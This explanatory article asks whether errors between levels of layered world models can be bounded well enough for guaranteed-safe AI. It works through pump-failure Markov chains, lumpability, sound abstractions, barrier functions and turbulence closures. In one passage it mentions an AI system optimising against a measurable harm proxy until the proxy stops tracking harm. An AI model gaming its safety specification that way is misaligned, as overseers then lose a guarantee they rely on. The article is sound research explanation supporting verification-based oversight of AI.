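# Can errors in layered coarse-grained world models be bounded well enough for safety guarantees?

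## What is a layered world model, and what would a guarantee about it promise?

A world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world changes and how it responds to what people or machines do in it. A layered world model describes the same part of the world at several levels of detail. The lowest level might follow individual molecules, while the highest records only whether a machine is running. Scientists and engineers have long worked this way, because nobody can simulate a power station molecule by molecule and most questions about one can be answered without that much detail.

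Each level approximates the one below, so each can be wrong about it. A small error is harmless for many purposes, but it matters more when someone proves at a high level of the model that an accident is improbable and then relies on that proof in the real plant. Some researchers hope to use such proofs to make advanced AI systems safe. Whether they can rely on a proof outside the model depends on how large the errors between levels are and whether anyone can prove a limit on them.

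### One system at several levels

The water that cools a power plant can be described at several levels of detail. At the molecular level, its state is the position and velocity of every molecule, and a litre holds about 3 × 10²⁵ of them. A fluid model replaces the molecules with a density, a velocity and a temperature at each point in the pipes. Engineers who design the cooling loop keep only a flow rate for each pipe, the temperature at a few places and the condition of each pump. In a model of the whole plant, the loop may be a single entry, "cooling available" or "cooling lost".

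Any two neighbouring levels in this stack are a fine model and a coarse model of the same system. The coarse-graining map sends each fine state to the coarse state that represents it. The map from molecules to fluid averages over small regions, and the map from fluid to loop adds up the flow across each pipe. Many fine states map to the same coarse state, so the coarse state does not determine the fine one. For example, an operator who knows only that cooling is available does not know how fast the water is moving, let alone where its molecules are.

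The coarse model also has its own rule for what happens next, and this rule may disagree with the fine model. To compare the two, start from one fine state and take two routes. Run the fine model for an hour and then apply the map, or apply the map first and run the coarse model for an hour. Both routes end in a coarse description, and the difference between the two results is the link error. If $F_t$ advances the fine model by a time $t$, $G_t$ does the same for the coarse model and $\varphi$ is the map, the link error from a starting state $x$ is

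$$|\varphi(F_t(x)) - G_t(\varphi(x))|.$$

Suppose the fluid model predicts a flow of 96 litres a second through a worn bend, and the loop model, using its standard formula for pressure loss, predicts 100. The link error is 4 litres a second. When the models give probabilities instead of definite values, we compare the probabilities they give for some event, such as the loop losing its flow within a year.

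*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) illustrates how much a level should keep with the example of a simulated world for testing a simple robot. The simulation could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but it needs only the variables that make a difference to the robot, in enough detail to simulate how they change. The paper's formal definition of a world model is demanding in one respect, though. The model's present state must retain enough of the past that, given that state and the agent's action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next outcome.

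A guarantee is a proved upper limit on the probability of a stated harm, over a stated time, relative to a stated model. For a model $M$, a horizon of $n$ steps and a limit $\delta$, it has the form

$$P_M(\text{harm within } n \text{ steps}) \le \delta.$$

The guarantee has a horizon because a machine with any fixed chance of failing at each step will fail eventually. The words "relative to a stated model" matter more, because the proof covers only $M$, not a finer model or the plant. To extend the limit to the next finer model, somebody must also prove that the link error in the probability of failure within the horizon is at most some number $e$. The fine model's probability is then at most $\delta + e$. An engineer who needs a limit of $\delta$ in the fine model can require $\delta - e$ in the coarse one, leaving $e$ as the margin.

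### A pump with a hidden crack

A small example shows how this can go wrong. A pump in the cooling loop is sound, cracked or failed. In each time step, say a week, a sound pump cracks with probability 0.01 and a cracked pump fails with probability 0.1. Cracks do not heal, a pump cannot fail without cracking first, and nobody repairs a failed one. This fine-grained model is a Markov chain, a system that moves to its next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state.

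The operator cannot see a crack from outside, so the coarse model merges "sound" and "cracked" into one state, "working", with a single failure rate of 0.01 per step.

That rate is reasonable. In a population of pumps that has run for a long time, one in ten of those still working is cracked. The mix holds steady because, for every nine sound pumps and one cracked pump, the cracked group gains 0.09 of a pump per step and loses 0.1, so it shrinks by 1% a step, as the sound group does. A tenth of the cracked pumps fail at each step, which is 1% of all working pumps, so counting failures would give a rate of 0.01.

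Over 50 steps the coarse model predicts failure with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. For a cracked pump the fine model gives $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. A sound pump can survive in two ways: it never cracks, or it cracks and is still running at the end. The two chances add up to

$$0.99^{50} + \frac{0.99^{50} - 0.9^{50}}{9} \approx 0.67,$$

which leaves a 33% chance of failure.

| Pump at the start | Fails in the next step, fine model | Fails in the next step, coarse model | Fails within 50 steps, fine model | Fails within 50 steps, coarse model |
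|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0% | 1% | 33% | 39% |
| Cracked | 10% | 1% | 99.5% | 39% |
| Drawn from the long-running population | 1% | 1% | 39% | 39% |

So the coarse model gives exactly the right risk for the population as a whole, but the wrong risk for every pump whose condition is known. It overstates the risk for a sound pump by between six and seven percentage points, which may cost the operator some money, and understates the risk for a cracked pump by 60 points.

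Now suppose an unrealistically lenient rule allows a pump to stay in service if its chance of failing within 50 steps is at most 40%. Under the coarse model, every working pump provably passes. The proof is correct, but a cracked pump is still almost certain to fail. If the operator knows only that the pump is working, the lowest limit that holds in every case is 99.5%, which is correct but nearly useless. A proved limit is tight if it is close to the true value, and a lack of tightness can ruin a guarantee as thoroughly as an error in the proof.

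The coarse state also violates the condition about history. A pump known to be sound cannot fail in its first step. If it is still working, it fails in its second step with probability 0.001 and in its twenty-fifth with probability about 0.009. The chance of failure therefore depends on how long the pump has been working, which the state "working" does not record.

### When merging states loses nothing

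Some mergers are harmless, and the condition for them is lumpability, which the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell set out in 1960. Divide the states of a Markov chain into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$. In the definition that *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) uses, the chain is strongly lumpable if any two states $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the same block have the same probability of moving to each block:

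$$\Pr(W_{n+1} \in B_j \mid W_n = m_1) = \Pr(W_{n+1} \in B_j \mid W_n = m_2).$$

It then makes no difference which member of the block the system is in. The merged process is itself a Markov chain, and its link error is zero from every starting state and over every horizon. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) repeats Kemeny and Snell's example of the Land of Oz, where the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow give the same chance of sun the next day, so a forecaster who cares only about sun can merge them into "bad weather" without losing accuracy.

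Merging "sound" with "cracked" fails the test because a sound pump moves to "failed" with probability 0 and a cracked one with probability 0.1. Keeping "sound" separate and merging "cracked" with "failed" into "damaged" passes. Neither of the merged states ever leads back to "sound", so the condition holds, and the new coarse model gives the exact probability that a pump is damaged at any time. However, it no longer distinguishes a damaged pump that still runs from one that has stopped. Because every failed pump is damaged, the probability of damage is still an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit is 39% for a sound pump, against a true 33%, and an uninformative 100% for a cracked one. Lumpability therefore depends on both the system and the map, and a map that passes the test may not be able to express the harm that somebody wants to rule out.

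According to *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007), merging the states of a Markov chain usually produces a process that is not a Markov chain, and the definition of strong lumpability is little help in finding a good merger because the number of possible partitions grows too fast. Ten states can already be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

The rate of 0.01 looked so good because the chain is weakly lumpable. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls a chain weakly lumpable if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting mix of states, and nine sound pumps to one cracked is such a mix. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that ordinary (strong) lumpability does not depend on the starting mix, and defends it as easier to check by computer. That independence is useful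 for a safety proof because the operator's pump may not resemble the population. Where strong lumpability fails, the modeller has to accept some link error and try to bound it.

### Where the question arises in AI safety

Developers mostly judge the safety of an AI system by testing it, and tests can miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding proof. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one in which three components together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

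In their formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set instead of a single distribution lets the model leave some matters open, such as human behaviour. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions) with a world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that number. For the pump, the policy might be a maintenance schedule, and the number might be the probability that the pump runs for 50 steps without failing. Their ranking of verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and a proved upper limit on the probability of failure sits at 9. They also suggest limiting the guarantee to a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

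They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The numbers indicate rigour and are unrelated to the levels of a layered model.

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have made.
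- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Layered models come in at Level 4. A sound abstraction is a coarse model that allows every behaviour the fine model allows, and perhaps others. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious and expect it to need an immense amount of computation. To reduce the computation, they suggest building approximate models from other approximate models, just as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They acknowledge that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and verify but its predictions less accurate.

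A good approximation can be unsound. The pump's coarse model approximates the population well, yet it rules out the 10% failure rate of a cracked pump. For the details of nesting, the paper refers readers to Tegmark and Omohundro (2023). *Provably safe systems*, their paper, lists the matter among its challenge problems. It says that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to "quantify and bound errors" in that approximation and turn them into practical limits on behaviour. It adds that formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists use would be valuable. The step that nesting depends on was therefore still a research proposal in 2023.

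Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) also includes multi-level models among the open problems for an agent smaller than the world it reasons about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment, citing recent work in which agents learn world models whose abstraction error can be measured.

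The largest practical effort may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. Its first plan, from 2024, was to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA (2025) then widened the work from controlling physical systems to general tools for mathematical assurance, though guarantees about physical systems remain part of it. One example of a specification in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

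### Three gaps

Even with a flawless proof about the top level, safety can fail in three places. The first is the gap between the specification and what people want. For example, a system can easily satisfy a limit on pump failures by never switching the pump on, but the plant then overheats. "Harm" is much harder to define than "pump failure", and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking it once an AI system optimises against that proxy. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

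Another gap lies between the lowest level and reality. Pumps may also stop when the power goes out, for example, an event the three-state model leaves out. Comparing that model with a coarser one will never reveal the omission. The gap may be very small if the stack reaches down to fundamental physics. Omohundro argues this in a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Chemical bonds involve energies below 10 electronvolts, and he estimates that the established theories hold up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. But this argument doesn't cover a stack that begins with pipes and pumps, and researchers dispute whether anyone can build adequate models of the settings in which advanced AI will act.

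Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for $n$ steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 95% over 50 steps and 37% over 1,000. Using the bound still requires a value for $\epsilon$, which for the lowest level can come only from observation.

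The gap between levels is different because both sides of it are mathematical. We can calculate from the two sets of transition probabilities, without testing a real pump, that merging "sound" with "cracked" can hide 60 percentage points of risk. The calculation is far harder for molecules and fluids, but someone could still prove a theorem about the link error.

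## When does a proof on a coarse model hold for the finer one?

A safety proof about a coarse model also holds for the fine model if the coarse model is a sound abstraction. The pump model with a single failure rate was not one. A sound abstraction may allow events that the fine model does not, which makes a proof harder to find but cannot invalidate it.

### Sound abstractions

The argument is easiest to see without probabilities. Let $F(x)$ be the set of states that the fine model can reach from $x$ in one step, let $G(a)$ be the same for a coarse state $a$, and let $\varphi$ be the coarse-graining map. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

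$$\varphi(F(x)) \subseteq G(\varphi(x)) \quad \text{for every fine state } x.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as $f;a \preceq a;g$, where $f$ and $g$ are the fine and coarse dynamics, $a$ links each fine state to the coarse states that may represent it, and the semicolon means "followed by". The left side steps the fine model and then maps the result to coarse states, while the right side maps first and then steps the coarse model. These are the same two routes behind the link error, but here they need not agree, as long as the second allows every result of the first.

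Suppose someone proves that the coarse model cannot reach a harmful state within $n$ steps, where a coarse state counts as harmful if it represents even one harmful fine state. Any path of $n$ steps in the fine model can be mapped, state by state, to the coarse model. By the condition, each mapped state is a permitted successor of the one before, so the mapped path is a path of the coarse model. That path avoids every harmful coarse state, so the fine path avoids every harmful fine state.

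With probabilities, each coarse state $a$ needs a set $\Gamma(a)$ of possible distributions over the next coarse state. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call such a model sound if the set always contains the true distribution, whichever fine state the system is in. Let $V_n(a)$ be the highest probability of harm within $n$ steps that the coarse model allows from $a$. It equals 1 if $a$ is harmful. For any other state $V_0(a) = 0$, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution at each step:

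$$V_{n+1}(a) = \max_{\gamma \in \Gamma(a)} \sum_{a'} \gamma(a')\, V_n(a').$$

Let $p_n(x)$ be the probability of harm within $n$ steps in the fine model. Then $p_n(x) \le V_n(\varphi(x))$ for every $n$. This is clear for $n = 0$ and wherever $\varphi(x)$ is harmful. If it holds for $n$, then for any other $x$

$$p_{n+1}(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x,x')\, p_n(x') \le \sum_{x'} P(x,x')\, V_n(\varphi(x')) \le V_{n+1}(\varphi(x)).$$

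The last step works because grouping the fine successors $x'$ by coarse state gives a distribution in $\Gamma(\varphi(x))$, and the adversary chooses one that is at least as bad. A limit $\delta$ proved for the coarse model therefore holds unchanged for the fine model.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem of this form for systems controlled by a trained neural network. They tested the method on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with hardware faults that sometimes garble the network's commands. They covered the continuous state space with boxes, worked out which action the network chooses in each part of a box, and computed the worst-case probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Splitting the boxes further gave more accurate bounds on that probability.

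The implication holds in only one direction. A path to harm in the coarse model may match no path in the fine one, so failing to prove the coarse model safe doesn't show whether the fine model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this limitation in their definition of a guaranteed safe system, under which the world model should overestimate the AI system's possible effects wherever feasible.

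A proved error bound can turn an ordinary approximation into a sound abstraction. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for systems of the form $dx/dt = f(x)$. They train a neural network $N$ to imitate $f$ on sample points. A solver for logical formulas then searches the whole region of interest for a point where $N$ and $f$ differ by more than $\epsilon$. If it finds one, the point joins the training data and the network trains again. If it proves that none exists, the abstraction is

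$$\frac{dx}{dt} = N(x) + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \epsilon,$$

where the disturbance $d$ may take any value up to $\epsilon$ at any moment. Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this one, since $d$ can always equal $f(x) - N(x)$.

The network keeps all the variables of the original but simplifies the equations into linear pieces that existing verification tools can handle. On standard benchmarks the method did about as well as Flow*, a leading tool for nonlinear systems, and it worked on some systems that violate Flow*'s assumptions about smoothness. The test problems were small. Abate and colleagues note that the largest model in the field's annual competition had seven variables.

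### Plans with a margin

A controlled system allows a different kind of proof. An engineer plans in the coarse model and then steers the fine system along the plan. The fine system must therefore be able to follow whatever the coarse model does, which is the reverse of what a sound abstraction requires. The fine system rarely follows exactly, so the control theorists Girard and Pappas proposed the approximate simulation relation, which allows an error of up to a fixed $\epsilon$.

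Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, restate the definition of an approximate alternating simulation relation, which pairs coarse states with fine ones. Each coarse starting state must have a fine partner, and the outputs of paired states, such as their positions, must differ by at most $\epsilon$. Whatever input the planner applies to the coarse model, some input to the fine system must keep the two states paired. The outputs therefore stay within $\epsilon$ of each other for as long as both systems run.

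If a robot's route in the coarse model clears an obstacle by 0.5 m and $\epsilon$ is 0.3 m, the matching route in the fine model clears it by at least 0.2 m. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) proves the general rule that if a controller keeps the coarse model inside the safe region shrunk by $\epsilon$, the matching controller keeps the fine model inside the original region. If the relation also holds in the other direction, a coarse plan with the required margin exists whenever the fine model can stay far enough from every obstacle. In this example, if the fine model can stay 0.6 m away, the coarse model can stay at least the required 0.3 m away.

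The error can stay bounded because the controller keeps pulling the fine system back towards the plan. If each step halves the distance between the system and the plan and adds at most 0.15 m, a distance that starts below 0.3 m stays below 0.3 m.

But $\epsilon$ also depends on the plan. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the coarse model has only a position, and the planner sets its velocity directly. In the fine model, the controller can change the velocity only through a limited acceleration. If the planned velocity jumps, the fine system overshoots, so no small $\epsilon$ holds for every plan. Huang and colleagues therefore use a looser relation that also depends on the planner's current input. With it they prove an error of at most 0.5 units for plans whose velocity changes no faster than 0.0486 units per unit of time, with a further limit on sudden jumps. In a simulation where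 the planned velocity rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 time units, their controller kept the error below 0.5, while one built by Girard and Pappas's method did not. A safety proof that uses such an $\epsilon$ must therefore also limit the plans.

### When the match can fail at random

Noise can push the two models apart however well the controller works. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, handle this by adding a second number, $\delta$. They run the two models side by side on linked random events (a coupling). While the pair is matched, the outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$, and at each step the pair stays matched with probability at least $1 - \delta$. (This $\delta$ describes the link between the models and is different from the $\delta$ in a guarantee, which limits harm.) *Compositional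 Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses the same pair of numbers for systems made of connected parts, and *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) uses them for groups of agents.

For a harm that the outputs reveal, their main theorem implies

$$P_{\text{fine}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{coarse}}(\text{within } \epsilon \text{ of harm}) + 1 - (1-\delta)^{N+1}$$

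over the times $0, 1, \dots, N$. The last term is the probability that the match has failed by time $N$. Once it fails, nothing ties the fine model to the coarse one, and the proof has to treat every such run as harmful. The match must survive each step in turn, so the chance of failure accumulates, as it does in Dalrymple and colleagues' allowance for a wrong world model. Here, though, someone can calculate $\delta$ from the two models instead of estimating it from observation.

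Haesaert and colleagues tried the method on building heating. In one example the fine model had two room temperatures, the outdoor temperature and random noise, and the coarse model kept only the two room temperatures. They chose $\epsilon = 0.16$ degrees and $\delta = 0.073$. In a simulation of 200 steps, the error exceeded 0.16 degrees four times, while $\delta$ allows for about 15. They restored the match after each failure by resetting the coarse model. However, these numbers are nearly worthless as a guarantee that the match never fails, because the last term reaches 53% after ten steps and is practically 100% after 200.

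Their other example was more favourable because it had a short horizon. In a five-variable model of an office, the air temperature had to stay within half a degree of its target for 30 minutes, or six steps. They reduced this to a model with one or two variables, narrowed the permitted band by $\epsilon$, and computed an 84.1% probability that the small model stays inside it. They then subtracted 9.8 points because the computation used a grid and 5.9 points because the match between the two models might fail, which left a proved probability of at least 68.4% for the full model. The numerical approximation therefore loosened the bound more than the coarse-graining did. The grid had 26 million points, and the calculation took just under 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

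### Carrying a barrier function over to a quadrotor

A controller can use a control barrier function $b$ instead of following a plan. This function assigns every state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative otherwise. The closer $b$ is to zero, the more slowly the controller may let it fall, so $b$ never becomes negative. Formally, the controller must keep $db/dt \ge -\alpha(b)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

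Designing such a function for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is hard because the craft has to tilt before it can move sideways. It is much easier for a double integrator, an idealised point that can accelerate at once in any direction. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, propose a way to design the function on the simple model and use it on the complicated one. For a fine state $x$ they find the closest coarse state $\Pi(x)$, measure the remaining mismatch $V$ between the two, and define

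$$b_{\text{fine}}(x) = b_{\text{coarse}}(\Pi(x)) - \varphi(V(\Pi(x), x)).$$

In this formula $\varphi$ is a margin that grows with the mismatch and is zero when the mismatch is zero. It must also grow fast enough to satisfy

$$\varphi'(s)\,\alpha_V(s) \ge \alpha(\varphi(s)) + r(s),$$

where $\alpha_V$ describes how quickly the controller reduces the mismatch and $r$ covers any remaining difference in dynamics. The inequality involves only functions of one variable, so it is no harder to solve for a system with many variables. Their theorem is that $b_{\text{fine}}$ is then a valid barrier function for the fine system.

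They tested the method in a simulation of a quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles. The original flight path hit some of them. A safety filter that changed the commands only as much as the barrier condition required kept the quadrotor clear of all the obstacles.

Bousias and colleagues take this as confirming the margin's role, but by their own formulas the margin in the test was zero. The double integrator's state is a position and a velocity. The quadrotor has both, so the closest coarse state matches both exactly and $V = 0$. The spare clearance came from the enlarged radii they gave the obstacles.

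The theorem also has a gap. The definition of a barrier function requires that at least one command satisfies the condition in each state, but the proof assumes that every command does. The difference matters for a quadrotor, whose thrust acts only along its own axis. A level quadrotor drifting sideways towards an obstacle cannot brake until it has tilted, whereas the double integrator can brake at once. The proof does support a weaker result, that the quadrotor stays safe for as long as the filter can find a command that meets the condition.

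### Intervals, tightness and cost

For a system with finitely many states, such as the pump, the simplest sound abstraction gives each transition a range of probabilities. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an interval Markov chain as a Markov chain with lower and upper bounds on its transition probabilities instead of exact values. An interval Markov decision process is the equivalent for a system with a controller.

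For a working pump, the probability of failure in a given week lies in the interval [0, 0.1], where 0 applies to a sound pump and 0.1 to a cracked one. The model with this interval is a sound abstraction. If the adversary picks 0.1 every week, the upper bound on the risk of failure over 50 weeks is again 99.5%. This is far above the 33% risk for a pump that starts sound, because the interval model cannot represent the fact that such a pump has to crack before it can fail. Adding the fact that the first week is safe lowers the bound only to 99.4%, since the adversary can still pick 0.1 for the other 49 weeks.

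Splitting "working" back into "sound" and "cracked" shrinks each interval to a single number and restores the exact 33%, but it also restores the fine model. Other splits can offer a better trade-off between precision and model size. The model that separates "sound" from "damaged" also has only two states, and it gives a limit of 39% for a sound pump. The choice of which states to group together can matter as much as the number of states.

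A finite model of a continuous system usually has the cells of a grid as its states. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) notes that designers can make $\epsilon$ as small as they like, but a smaller $\epsilon$ requires a larger finite model. The number of cells rises steeply with the number of variables. A grid that divides each of seven variables into 100 parts has 10¹⁴ cells, and halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 128.

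Researchers have found ways to get tighter bounds from the same amount of computation. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids at once, each with cells twice as wide as those in the grid below. In its example of a system that moves in circles among obstacles, the new algorithm used the widest cells almost everywhere and narrow ones only near the obstacles and the edge of the safe region, and it ran twice as fast as its predecessor. Each grid is a sound abstraction of the original system, but the grids are generally not sound abstractions of one another, so a stack of models that are each sound for the lowest level is not automatically sound from one level to the next.

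Gracia and Lahijanian improve on ordinary intervals, which bound the probability of each next cell separately and so lose information about cells taken together. In one of their examples, the true system lands in one of two cells with a probability of at least one fifth. The interval model allows a probability of zero for both, because neither cell is certain to receive any of that fifth. Their alternative assigns the fifth to the pair and lets the adversary choose only how to divide it between them. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than intervals for the same division of the state space, and in their experiments it offered a good balance of tightness, memory and computing time.

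Dalrymple accepts that tighter limits take more computing time, but argues that this need not endanger anyone. He thinks a computer can find a sound limit on a probability in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states. If the limit is too loose to justify using the AI system, the system stays contained and the project fails without doing harm. In the pump example, a limit of 99.5% would likewise keep every pump out of service, cracked or not. But that would also leave the plant without cooling, so a loose limit is harmless only if the operator can safely wait for a better proof.

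He does not expect existing model-checking methods, which compute such limits by working through a model's states, to scale well. He thinks powerful AI will have to help search for proofs, and that these proofs will combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one huge coarse-graining. He thinks the hard part is developing a framework for building world models out of smaller ones, and he would tackle that first.

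### Where the numbers come from

All these theorems assume a known fine model and a proved $\epsilon$, $\delta$ or interval. Bacci and Parker assume they know the physics of the cart and the pendulum. The solver in *Neural Abstractions* needs the formula for $f$. If an engineer measures the error at a thousand points and takes the largest value as $\epsilon$, the theorem no longer applies, because the error may be larger at a point between them.

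Data can replace part of the fine model. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds intervals from samples of an unknown system. The method still needs a known upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply its behaviour can change between neighbouring states, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Allowing for the worst behaviour between samples can also enlarge the set of reachable states, so the model includes transitions that never occurred in the data and its bounds become looser.

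Physicists have equations for both molecules and fluids, but they also need to prove that the two descriptions stay close. This is hard because the fluid equations omit most of the variables that determine how the molecules move.

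## Why do coarse equations not close?

A set of equations is closed if its only unknowns are the variables it predicts. The equations of motion for every molecule in a litre of water are closed. Averaging such equations usually leaves a term that depends on the discarded detail. A closure is an assumption that replaces this term with something the coarse model can compute. Much of the link error between a fine and a coarse model comes from that replacement.

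### Averaging creates an unknown

The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose water passes a point at 1 m/s half the time and at 3 m/s the other half. Its average speed is 2 m/s, whose square is 4, but its squared speed averages 5. A steady flow of 2 m/s has the same average speed, but its squared speed averages 4. The average speed alone is therefore not enough to tell the two flows apart.

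Fluid equations contain such products because a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. For a fluid of constant density, here set to 1, the Navier–Stokes equations are

$$\partial_t u_i + \partial_j (u_i u_j) = -\partial_i p + \nu \nabla^2 u_i, \qquad \partial_i u_i = 0,$$

where $u_i$ is the velocity in direction $i$, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity, and a repeated index means a sum over the three directions. In the 1890s Osborne Reynolds split each velocity into an average $U_i$ and a fluctuation $u_i'$ that averages to zero. The average of the product is then

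$$\langle u_i u_j \rangle = U_i U_j + \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle,$$

and averaging the whole equation gives

$$\partial_t U_i + \partial_j (U_i U_j) = -\partial_i P + \nu \nabla^2 U_i - \partial_j R_{ij}, \qquad R_{ij} = \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle.$$

The averages obey the original equation with one added term, which involves $R_{ij}$, the Reynolds stress up to a sign. $R_{ij}$ has six independent components, and the averaged equations don't determine them.

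The obvious remedy is to derive an equation for $R_{ij}$. Subtract the averaged equation from the original to get an equation for $u_i'$, multiply it by $u_j'$, add the same expression with $i$ and $j$ exchanged, and average again:

$$\partial_t R_{ij} + U_k \partial_k R_{ij} = -R_{ik}\,\partial_k U_j - R_{jk}\,\partial_k U_i - \partial_k \langle u_i' u_j' u_k' \rangle + \text{pressure and viscous terms}.$$

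Now the average of three fluctuations, which has ten independent components, is unknown, and its equation contains averages of four. The equation $x' = -x^2$ shows the same pattern in one variable. If $x$ starts from a random value, then $\langle x \rangle$ changes at the rate $-\langle x^2 \rangle$, $\langle x^2 \rangle$ at the rate $-2\langle x^3 \rangle$, and so on without end. Mathematicians call this a moment hierarchy. Wherever a modeller stops, there is one more unknown than there are equations, and a closure has to supply the missing average.

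Large-eddy simulation averages the flow over small regions of space, which keeps the large eddies but leaves the sub-filter stress $\overline{u_i u_j} - \bar u_i \bar u_j$ unknown. A common closure for this stress treats the small eddies as extra viscosity that drains energy from the larger flow. Reyes, Tsai and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifiability and Limit Consistency of Eddy Viscosity Large Eddy Simulation* that nobody has found a perfect closure.

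### The exact coarse equation has a memory

An exact coarse equation does exist. Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori derived its general form in the 1960s, and a system of two variables is enough to show it. Keep $x$ and discard $y$ in

$$x' = -x + y, \qquad y' = 0.5x - ky.$$

Treating $x$ as known, solve the equation for $y$:

$$y(t) = e^{-kt} y(0) + 0.5 \int_0^t e^{-k(t-s)} x(s)\, ds.$$

Substituting this into the equation for $x$ gives

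$$x'(t) = \underbrace{-x(t)}_{\text{present state}} + \underbrace{0.5 \int_0^t e^{-k(t-s)} x(s)\, ds}_{\text{memory of the past}} + \underbrace{e^{-kt} y(0)}_{\text{initial fine state}}.$$

The exact rate of change of $x$ depends on its present value, its past values and the unknown starting value of $y$. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* illustrates this dependence on the past with billiard balls. If a model follows only three of the balls on a table, one of them may hit an unobserved ball, which later hits another of the three. The later collision seems to have no cause unless the model takes account of the earlier one.

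For a real fluid, the exact equation is no easier to use than the original, because calculating the memory requires the motion of the discarded variables. The usual closure therefore drops it. In the example, it assumes that $y$ has already settled at the value $0.5x/k$, where the present $x$ would hold it. Then $x' = -(1 - 0.5/k)\,x$, so $x$ decays at the rate $1 - 0.5/k$. Solving both equations together gives the exact slow rate,

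$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(k + 1 - \sqrt{(k-1)^2 + 2}\right).$$

The table compares the two, along with the value of $x$ after one unit of time if it starts at 1.

| $k$ | Decay rate, closure | Decay rate, exact | $x(1)$, closure | $x(1)$, exact, if $y(0)=0$ | $x(1)$, exact, if $y(0)=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Closures work when the discarded variables are much faster than the kept ones. With $k = 10$, $y$ adjusts about ten times as fast as $x$, and the closure is good. With $k = 1$, they change at similar speeds, so the closure's decay rate is badly wrong and the starting value of $y$ nearly doubles the result.

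Molecules in air at room temperature collide billions of times a second, far faster than most flows change, which is why the fluid equations are so accurate. Turbulence has no such gap in timescales, since eddies slightly too small for the coarse model change almost as slowly as the smallest ones it keeps. Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason the closure problem remains so hard in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*. Even a very small memory term may matter too. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases in which simulations that omitted such a term were inaccurate.

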